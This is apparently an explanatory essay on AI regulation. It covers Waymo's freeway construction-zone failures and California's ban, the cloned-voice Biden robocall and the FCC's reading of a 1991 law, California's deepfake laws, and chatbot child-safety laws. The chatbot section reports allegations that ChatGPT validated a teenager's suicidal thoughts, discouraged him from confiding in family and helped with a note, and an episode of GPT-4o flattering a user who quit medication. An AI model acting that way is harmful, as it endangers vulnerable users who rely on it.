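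Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in, lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard.

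Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo owns the whole fleet and replaces the software itself, so no car had to go back to a dealer. The new version was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

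The earlier fix didn't work well enough. Waymo's recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and footage of an officer swerving in front of it spread online.

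On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways, under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. A spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the "recurring incursions" posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

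The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no power. Waymo called the pause voluntary, but continuing elsewhere would have been awkward because the same software drives the cars in every city and six of the spring incidents had happened in Phoenix. A permit normally binds one company in one state, but a company with a single national fleet may struggle to limit the consequences to that state.

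Two days later Waymo filed two federal recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no permanent fix, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV had not announced an end to the restriction by early December.

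According to the company, nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents and no car hit anything in a closed lane. Under the OECD's narrower definition, these events would count as hazards, not incidents. The permit rules still let the DMV act on a risk without waiting for an injury.

### Average safety and specific failures

Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. In September 2026 it reported that, across 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, or 3.8 per million miles, and Waymo had about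 185, or 0.7 per million miles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also favored Waymo but found a smaller effect. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, the two results together make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

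These figures are the basis for regulating by overall crash rate. People mostly want road safety to mean fewer deaths and injuries, and a crash rate measures that directly. A passenger who cannot take a robotaxi will probably travel in a car with a human driver. If Waymo's estimate is right, replacing a million of its miles with human driving causes about three extra injury crashes. People are unlikely to connect those crashes with the regulator's decision or film them for social media. A limit on the crash rate would also remain meaningful when the software changes, and officials would not have to foresee every way a car could fail.

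But the average is little help in judging the situation that worried the DMV. Waymo's mileage data cover only the period to the end of June 2026, before the autumn incidents, and by then the company had offered freeway trips for less than eight months, with interruptions. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing does not change the crash rate. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a related problem raised by Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

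The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each of the eleven autumn incursions had carried a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance that all eleven ended harmlessly. With workers on foot in the lane, one collision could kill several people, and those workers don't share the benefit that passengers get from a lower average risk.

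Driverless cars also fail differently from people. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually doesn't, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is a fault in thousands. On 18 May, seven of them made the same kind of mistake. This seems the best reason to regulate specific failures even when a fleet's average record is excellent. Traffic law already treats people this way, since a driver can't escape a ticket for driving through a closure by pointing to twenty years without a crash. Shared software also allows one good correction to reach every car within days, which driver education cannot do.

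New failures keep appearing, and a company's fix may not work. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while its lights were flashing. It issued another recall in May 2026 because cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In November NHTSA began examining whether the school bus fix had failed, and most of the violations it is looking at happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

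Correcting one failure can also cause another. Waymo's June update gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, which could in principle make the cars worse at avoiding those hazards. A regulator who counted only incursions into roadworks would see an improvement and miss any decline in avoiding other hazards. Similarly, the Cruise car's response of pulling over was reasonable for most collisions but terrible when a person was under the car. A regulator would need the overall crash rate to tell whether a correction had done more harm than good.

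A crash rate is therefore a good basis for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road at all, and specific failures for deciding where it may drive. The DMV's order against Waymo comes close to this. It left the cars on surface streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week across the country, and barred them from the roads on which they had repeatedly failed. Reimer would ask for more before letting the service grow, and thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers.

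The order is less clear about how Waymo can return to the freeways, because the DMV has not published a number for how reliable the cars must be. A strict number would be hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter a closed lane less than once in every thousand encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a mistake. Simulation and tests with a safety driver could supply many of them, but a major software update would put the earlier results in doubt.

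## The fake Biden robocall and the reuse of an old telephone law

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of telephone and broadcasting, ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. The FCC could reinterpret an old statute much faster than Congress could pass a new one, and it had no permit to suspend, because nobody needs one to clone a voice. However, the penalties were based mostly on other laws, and the man behind the calls has refused to pay them.

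### The call and how investigators traced it

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed it at 8.57 am on Saturday 20 January to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans. The magician used ElevenLabs software, sent back two versions by 10.13 am and charged $150. The script used "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and ended its appeal with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

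Kramer hired a firm called Voice Broadcasting to make the calls and told it to display a false caller number, a practice known as spoofing. Fortune (2024) reported that the number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. Kramer reasoned that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. The message told listeners to call that number if they wanted no more calls, so Sullivan's phone kept ringing during dinner. The next morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general.

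Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7.12 pm on the Sunday. Other figures are lower because they measure different things. Kramer said he had targeted 5,000 people, and Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried some of the calls, counted 3,978 on its own network, according to CyberScoop.

It is possible to trace a spoofed call, because each phone company knows which company or customer handed it the call, whatever number appears on the screen. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could do this. An industry group that traces illegal calls followed the robocalls back to Lingo. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, which named its sister firm Voice Broadcasting and then Kramer. Investigators did not have to analyse the audio to trace the calls. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal calls. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted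 his role three days later.

Kramer was working for the presidential campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's Democratic opponents, but said the campaign knew nothing about the calls. He later testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI and thought of the calls as "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). If so, he staged a focusing event on purpose. But the FCC concluded that he had meant to deceive voters. His behaviour afterwards doesn't fit well with a public warning, since he kept quiet for five weeks and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

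### What the FCC decided

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits calls to homes "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person called has given "prior express consent". A similar ban covers mobile phones. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for calls that the FCC exempts. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded".

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) gave three main reasons for including cloned voices:

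- A cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. A federal appeals court had described the term in a similar way in 2023.
- The FCC had already ruled in 2020 that a call is still covered if a live employee chooses which recorded clips to play. It saw no reason to treat software that imitates a live employee more leniently.
- Congress passed the law because people considered automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever the message and whoever sent it. A more convincing voice does not remove that objection.

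Callers therefore need the same consent to use an AI voice as to use an ordinary recording. For advertising, the consent must be in writing. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, and advertising calls must offer a way to opt out. Callers do not have to say that the voice is artificial.

The headline of the FCC's announcement, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling. Such calls remain legal if the caller follows the rules, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) also states that the TCPA does not restrict recorded calls to landlines if they contain no advertising. On that reading, a campaign could play a cloned voice to landline voters who had never agreed to it, as long as the campaign identified itself.

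The commissioners adopted the ruling on 2 February, 12 days after the calls, and it took effect when they released it on 8 February. But the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, and had already suggested that the 1991 law covered voice cloning. Twenty-six state attorneys general endorsed that reading five days before Kramer's calls, and nobody who commented opposed it. The robocall probably sped up the ruling and gave it more publicity, but the FCC might well have issued it anyway. Similarly, the proposal for the American oil-spill legislation that followed the Exxon Valdez was ready before the disaster.

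The 1991 law covered Kramer's message even without the ruling. The message was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" would have applied even if a human impressionist had done the voice. The ruling matters more for calls in which an AI agent makes up its replies during the conversation. A company could have argued that such a call used neither a recording nor the kind of robotic voice that Congress had in mind in 1991.

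### Who was punished, and who paid

| Case | Law applied | Outcome | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | Caller ID rules | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | Yes |
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | $6 million fine, September 2024 | No |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | State criminal law on elections | Acquittal, June 2025 | |
| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and state election law | $22,500 and an injunction, November 2025 | No |

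The FCC fined Kramer for the false number, not for the cloned voice. It checked 3,000 of the calls and doubled its usual fine of $1,000 per spoofed call because the conduct was deliberate and harmful. The 2009 law covers false caller ID regardless of a call's content, so this fine would have had no legal basis if Kramer had sent the same recording from his own number.

Lingo's offence also concerned the caller ID. American phone companies attach a digital label to calls to show how far they trust the caller ID, and Lingo had given some of these calls the highest level of trust without checking. The company said it had followed all the rules and had no part in producing the calls. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) describes the settlement, which halved the proposed fine but required Lingo to verify its customers' identities using independent records. This requirement may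 do more to prevent a repeat than the fine on Kramer, because it applies to every customer who wants to send calls through Lingo.

State prosecutors had the hardest task. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) originally charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Eleven of each reached a jury in Belknap County, which acquitted him on all 22. The national Democratic Party had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot, although he won through write-in votes. The defence argued that the primary was therefore a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. These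 arguments concerned the wording of election laws and an unusual primary, and did not depend on AI.

The civil case was easier to win, partly because it required less proof and partly because Kramer never appeared. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculated $2,500 in damages for each of the three voters and tripled that amount because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. The final order also banned Kramer from doing anything similar nationwide.

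Kramer said he would pay neither the damages nor the $6 million fine (Insurance Journal, 2025). FCC robocall fines often go unpaid. The agency cannot collect them through the courts itself and has to ask the Department of Justice to sue. Between January 2018 and November 2023, it referred nine robocall cases to the department, which actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service.

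### The limits of reinterpretation

The FCC could act quickly because it did not change the statute, but for the same reason it could not extend the law beyond telephone calls. If Kramer had posted the same audio online as a video, the TCPA would not have applied. The law also covers only calls that a company makes, so it does not apply to an AI voice that answers a customer's call.

Courts may also disagree with the FCC. Until 2025, some federal courts treated its interpretations as binding in lawsuits under the TCPA. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a medical practice sued over unwanted faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC declared that the statute's term "telephone facsimile machine" did not include online fax services, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) explains. The lower court considered itself bound by that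 interpretation, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on 20 June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts must now interpret the law for themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

Like the fax decision, the AI voice ruling is an FCC declaration of how words from 1991 apply to a newer technology, so a judge could now reject it in a lawsuit. That seems unlikely for a plainly cloned voice. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that callers still need consent, and the ordinary meaning of "artificial" supports this. A harder case would be a person who talks live through software that changes their voice into Biden's, because the FCC's main reason for its ruling was that nobody is speaking the words.

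The FCC proposed further rules in August 2024. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would have required callers to disclose the use of AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of every call. It would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls. The FCC also proposed a definition of an "AI-generated call", but asked whether it needed one, since the words "artificial or prerecorded voice" already covered voice cloning.

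The proposal appears to have stalled. The comment period closed on 25 October 2024, less than two weeks before Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the FCC then turned to loosening its rules. In October 2025 it proposed simplifying or deleting several TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. Its April 2026 proposals focused on phone companies that let illegal calls through. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a duty to disclose AI in robocalls as something a pending bill would create.

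### California's laws on election deepfakes

California tried to regulate online material outside the FCC's authority. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody of a Kamala Harris presidential campaign video, in which a clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed three bills on election deepfakes.

Assembly Bill 2839 applied to the people who spread deepfakes. It prohibited them, in the 120 days before an election, from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive material that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It allowed parody only with a label, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris video, sued and said the label would fill the screen.

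Assembly Bill 2655 required large online platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, label others, and give users a way to complain. Musk's company X sued over the law.

Both cases went to John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento. In October 2024 he temporarily blocked most of AB 2839, leaving in place only a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only recordings. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws, for different reasons.

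AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The law restricted election speech based on its content, so the state had to show that the law restricted no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in fair elections, but the law also covered satire and false statements that had not injured anyone. Candidates could instead answer a fake publicly or sue for defamation. This objection is reasonable for a law that covered parody, but it is less convincing for a fake released the night before a vote, when a candidate has little time to answer and a lawsuit would come too late.

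AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 bars treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. California therefore could not make platforms responsible for removing their users' deepfakes, and Mendez did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

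The TCPA avoids much of this trouble because it gives people a right to refuse a certain kind of call, so no one has to decide whether the message is true. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the law's ban on robocalls to mobile phones after political consultants challenged it. The Court removed only an exception for collectors of government debt, because that exception favoured one kind of content.

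The third California law, Assembly Bill 2355, was not part of these lawsuits. It is much narrower, requiring political committees to label advertisements they generate or substantially alter with AI. It does not bind private citizens such as Kohls, and a consultant who wants to trick voters is unlikely to add the label. Several other states also have laws on political deepfakes. Mendez's decisions do not bind judges there, but challengers can use them as a model.

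New Hampshire's older rules on political phone calls are narrower still. They require a recorded political message to identify who sent it and who paid for it, and they prohibit callers from knowingly misrepresenting where a call comes from. The rules apply whether or not the voice is artificial, and violations of them accounted for four-fifths of the damages the court awarded against Kramer.

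## Teenage suicides and the chatbot laws of California and New York

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot character. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their parents sued the companies, and by the end of October 2026 California and New York had each passed two laws on companion chatbots. The FCC had dealt with cloned voices by interpreting a 1991 statute to cover them. No existing statute set out how a chatbot may talk to a child, so legislators had to decide that themselves, including how much praise to allow.

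### What the parents allege and what the companies answer

Setzer used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of a chatbot bill that summarises both cases, describes his romantic and sexual relationship with a character he had created. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that the company deliberately designed its chatbots to imitate human relationships and that this contributed to his death. When Setzer mentioned suicidal thoughts, the character told him not to hurt himself but stayed in its role. In their last exchange he hinted at what he intended, and the character replied affectionately. Software that looked only for explicit statements of suicidal intent would probably have missed the hint.

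Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information on methods and helped him write a note. They also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm.

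Character.AI expressed sorrow at Setzer's death, pointed to new protections for teenagers, and argued in court that the First Amendment protects what its characters say. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post that listed safeguards it wanted to improve and admitted that they could become less reliable in long conversations. In November 2025 the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

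The two accounts of the Raine case are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still encourage suicide in between. Suicide usually has several causes, so it will be hard to prove how much a conversation contributed. But the apps had kept a written record, which gave the parents evidence that someone judged by a hidden risk score doesn't have.

### What the courts have decided

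In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also allowed product liability claims, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its characters' messages. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlements set no legal precedent.

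The Raine case is now part of a much larger group of suits against OpenAI. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the latest comes from the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon.

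A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this as a familiar test that plaintiffs are applying to a new situation. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which requires them to show that the company was careless.

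### California's first law

Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that

- has a natural language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses, and
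- is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

The definition leaves out bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can't discuss sensitive or unrelated topics, and simple voice assistants. It depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what the company sells it for, so it probably covers ChatGPT, which people use for companionship as well as homework and programming. Still, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

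New York had chosen a different test in its first law, in force since 5 November 2025. Its definition covers only chatbots that remember the user's information and preferences, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A developer could perhaps avoid that definition by removing the unprompted questions, whereas California's wording is harder to avoid but also harder to apply.

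Under SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Before it lets a companion chatbot talk to anyone, the company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

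From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how often they referred someone to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret because it leaves out conversations where the chatbot should have made a referral but didn't. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

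SB 243 might have changed little for Adam Raine. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred him to help many times, and the law sets no standard for how well a protocol must work. A reminder every three hours is also a mild response to the allegation that a chatbot encouraged a suicide.

### The veto of a stricter bill

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, disordered eating or illegal activity, offering unsupervised therapy, having sexual conversations, being excessively sycophantic, or putting engagement before safeguards against these behaviours.

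Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please the user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after four days because it flattered users too much. The chatbot had replied "I am so proud of you" to a user who reported giving up medication for a "spiritual awakening."

Newsom objected to the bill's breadth. He feared that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors", and thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. Industry groups had similarly argued that advice on healthy eating is harmless to most teenagers but could encourage one with an eating disorder, and that the chatbot may have no indication of the disorder. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics also said the bill would make companies and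 regulators "arbiters of what is factual" because it defined sycophancy partly as putting a user's beliefs before factual accuracy.

The phrase "not foreseeably capable" was the bill's weak point. A language model can produce so many different replies that no test can show it will never produce a bad one. Companies could have complied much more easily with a duty to take reasonable precautions against the same harms, which is roughly what California adopted a year later. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

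### How OpenAI came to support Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work on a new bill. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media combined their rival ballot proposals on children and AI, but the issue returned to the legislature, where Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119. An industry coalition opposed the bill unless it was amended, but the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed a process open to every interested party.

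Forlini (2026) described the negotiations for Fortune in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and be costly to follow. Its policy chief had backed the goal of a national approach as Congress considered a moratorium on state laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed such laws. In 2026, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary instead worked with SB 1119's authors. After the bill passed, O'Leary said the company was "happy to support this bill" and expected it to set the standard for young people's safety with AI.

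The talks were sometimes heated, but Forlini's source would not disclose which points were contentious, so it is unclear what OpenAI gained. An earlier draft, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, required the attorney general to write rules for auditors and set up a process for qualified researchers, but the final law requires neither. Startups had complained about costs, and the final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. OpenAI was also facing the Raine suit and already offered parental controls, so it may have seen a law that required its competitors to offer them too as a reasonable bargain.

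Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. The exemption in the final text, GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is only partial. A company that bars minors avoids the risk assessments, time limits, restrictions on what the chatbot says, and audits, but it must still determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Prosecutors can fine it if it fails.

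The exemption makes sense for a company with no young customers. But it may also make excluding teenagers the cheapest way to comply, and Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 to avoid that result.

### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use a companion chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and persistent memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, are off by default. A company may turn memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective safeguards. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are, so even a 17-year-old is limited to two hours a day.

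The rule on memory traces fairly directly to the lawsuits. The law requires safeguards to prevent the "degradation of the operator's child safety measures" and mentions limits on long conversations as one option. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, the American suicide helpline, or do both. It can therefore skip the parental alert if it connects the child to a crisis line. Once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must inform a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a family that wanted to sue.

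A company must identify children by the age bracket that an operating system or app store supplies under another California law. If that doesn't work, it must use the age determination required by the state's law on addictive social media feeds. It can skip both steps by giving every user the protections meant for children.

Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from responding to a child in 14 ways, such as encouraging self-harm, diagnosing illnesses, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and praising the child out of proportion to the context. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, one bad reply does not in itself prove a violation. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual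 harm can sue for damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The law does not include the $1,000 minimum for damages in SB 243.

Adam's Law itself requires the independent audits that news reports mentioned. An outside auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and then every two years. A separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, only determines which of two versions of the audit section applies. The version that applies without AB 1405 has its own rules on auditors' independence.

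The timetable for Adam's Law appears to leave a gap. The law deletes the part of SB 243 about users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminders, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them. But most of the replacement duties don't begin until 1 July 2027. Unless the legislature fixes this, companies will have fewer specific duties towards children in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 243's suicide protocol will stay in force throughout.

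### New York's list of banned features

New York's legislature passed its second chatbot law in early June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, had campaigned for it. The sponsor said the case of a 16-year-old had inspired the bill, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*. Industry seems to have had less influence on the text than in California. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said the bill was produced by lawmakers, the attorney general and child safety advocates, "not by the industry it regulates".

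New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies the new term "covered AI companion" to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition leaves out companionship and covers almost every chatbot except business tools and bots that can respond only on a narrow topic. The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Eleven are specific, and the twelfth lets the attorney general add others that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

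| | Adam's Law (California) | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Nearly all general chatbots |
| Main duty | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, plus time limits and audits | No banned features for minors |
| If a user's age is unknown | Find out, or protect everyone | No banned features until the company has checked |
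| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 or $15,000 per child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue under the law | Prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general |
| Start | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |

Some of New York's bans, such as those on encouraging self-harm, secrecy and isolation, are close to California's. Others go much further and bar a chatbot from presenting anything as its personal opinion, even if the child asks for one, or implying that it has a professional relationship with the child. They also bar it from using information about a child's health or personal life from an earlier session.

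### A chatbot praises an essay

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a school essay is any good, and the chatbot praises it. The California and New York laws treat replies like this differently.

| Reply | Adam's Law | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "The opening states the argument clearly." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I think the opening is strong." | Allowed | Banned as a personal opinion |
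| "I loved reading this." | Company should try to prevent it, as a claim to emotion | Banned for suggesting human emotion |
| "This is the best essay anyone your age has written." | Company should try to prevent it, as disproportionate praise | Banned as flattery |

In California, a company could defend itself over the last two replies by showing that it had trained and tested the chatbot to give measured feedback. New York's law has no such defence and doesn't define flattery. The word usually means excessive or insincere praise, so honest praise for a good essay should be safe, but the company would need to know that the essay was good.

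The second row shows the oddest result. The first reply also judges the essay, but it is not "framed as" the chatbot's own opinion, so the developer can comply by removing "I think". This might make the chatbot seem a little less like a person, but the chatbot could still tell every student in impersonal language that their work was excellent, unless the ban on sycophancy covered such praise.

Memory is a bigger practical problem. If the student's essay is about their parents' divorce and they return the next day with a second draft, the chatbot may not use what the student told it the day before, so the student would have to paste everything in again. California's default settings also switch off memory for a 15-year-old, but a parent can switch it on.

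A chatbot that always praises schoolwork may also approve of a delusion or a plan for self-harm, since the same training can produce both. This connects such a strict rule about essays to the deaths that led to it, even if the rule may look absurd next to them. But banning mild praise is not necessarily a good way to prevent the serious cases. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" describes the actual problem more closely.

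### Vagueness, free speech and age checks

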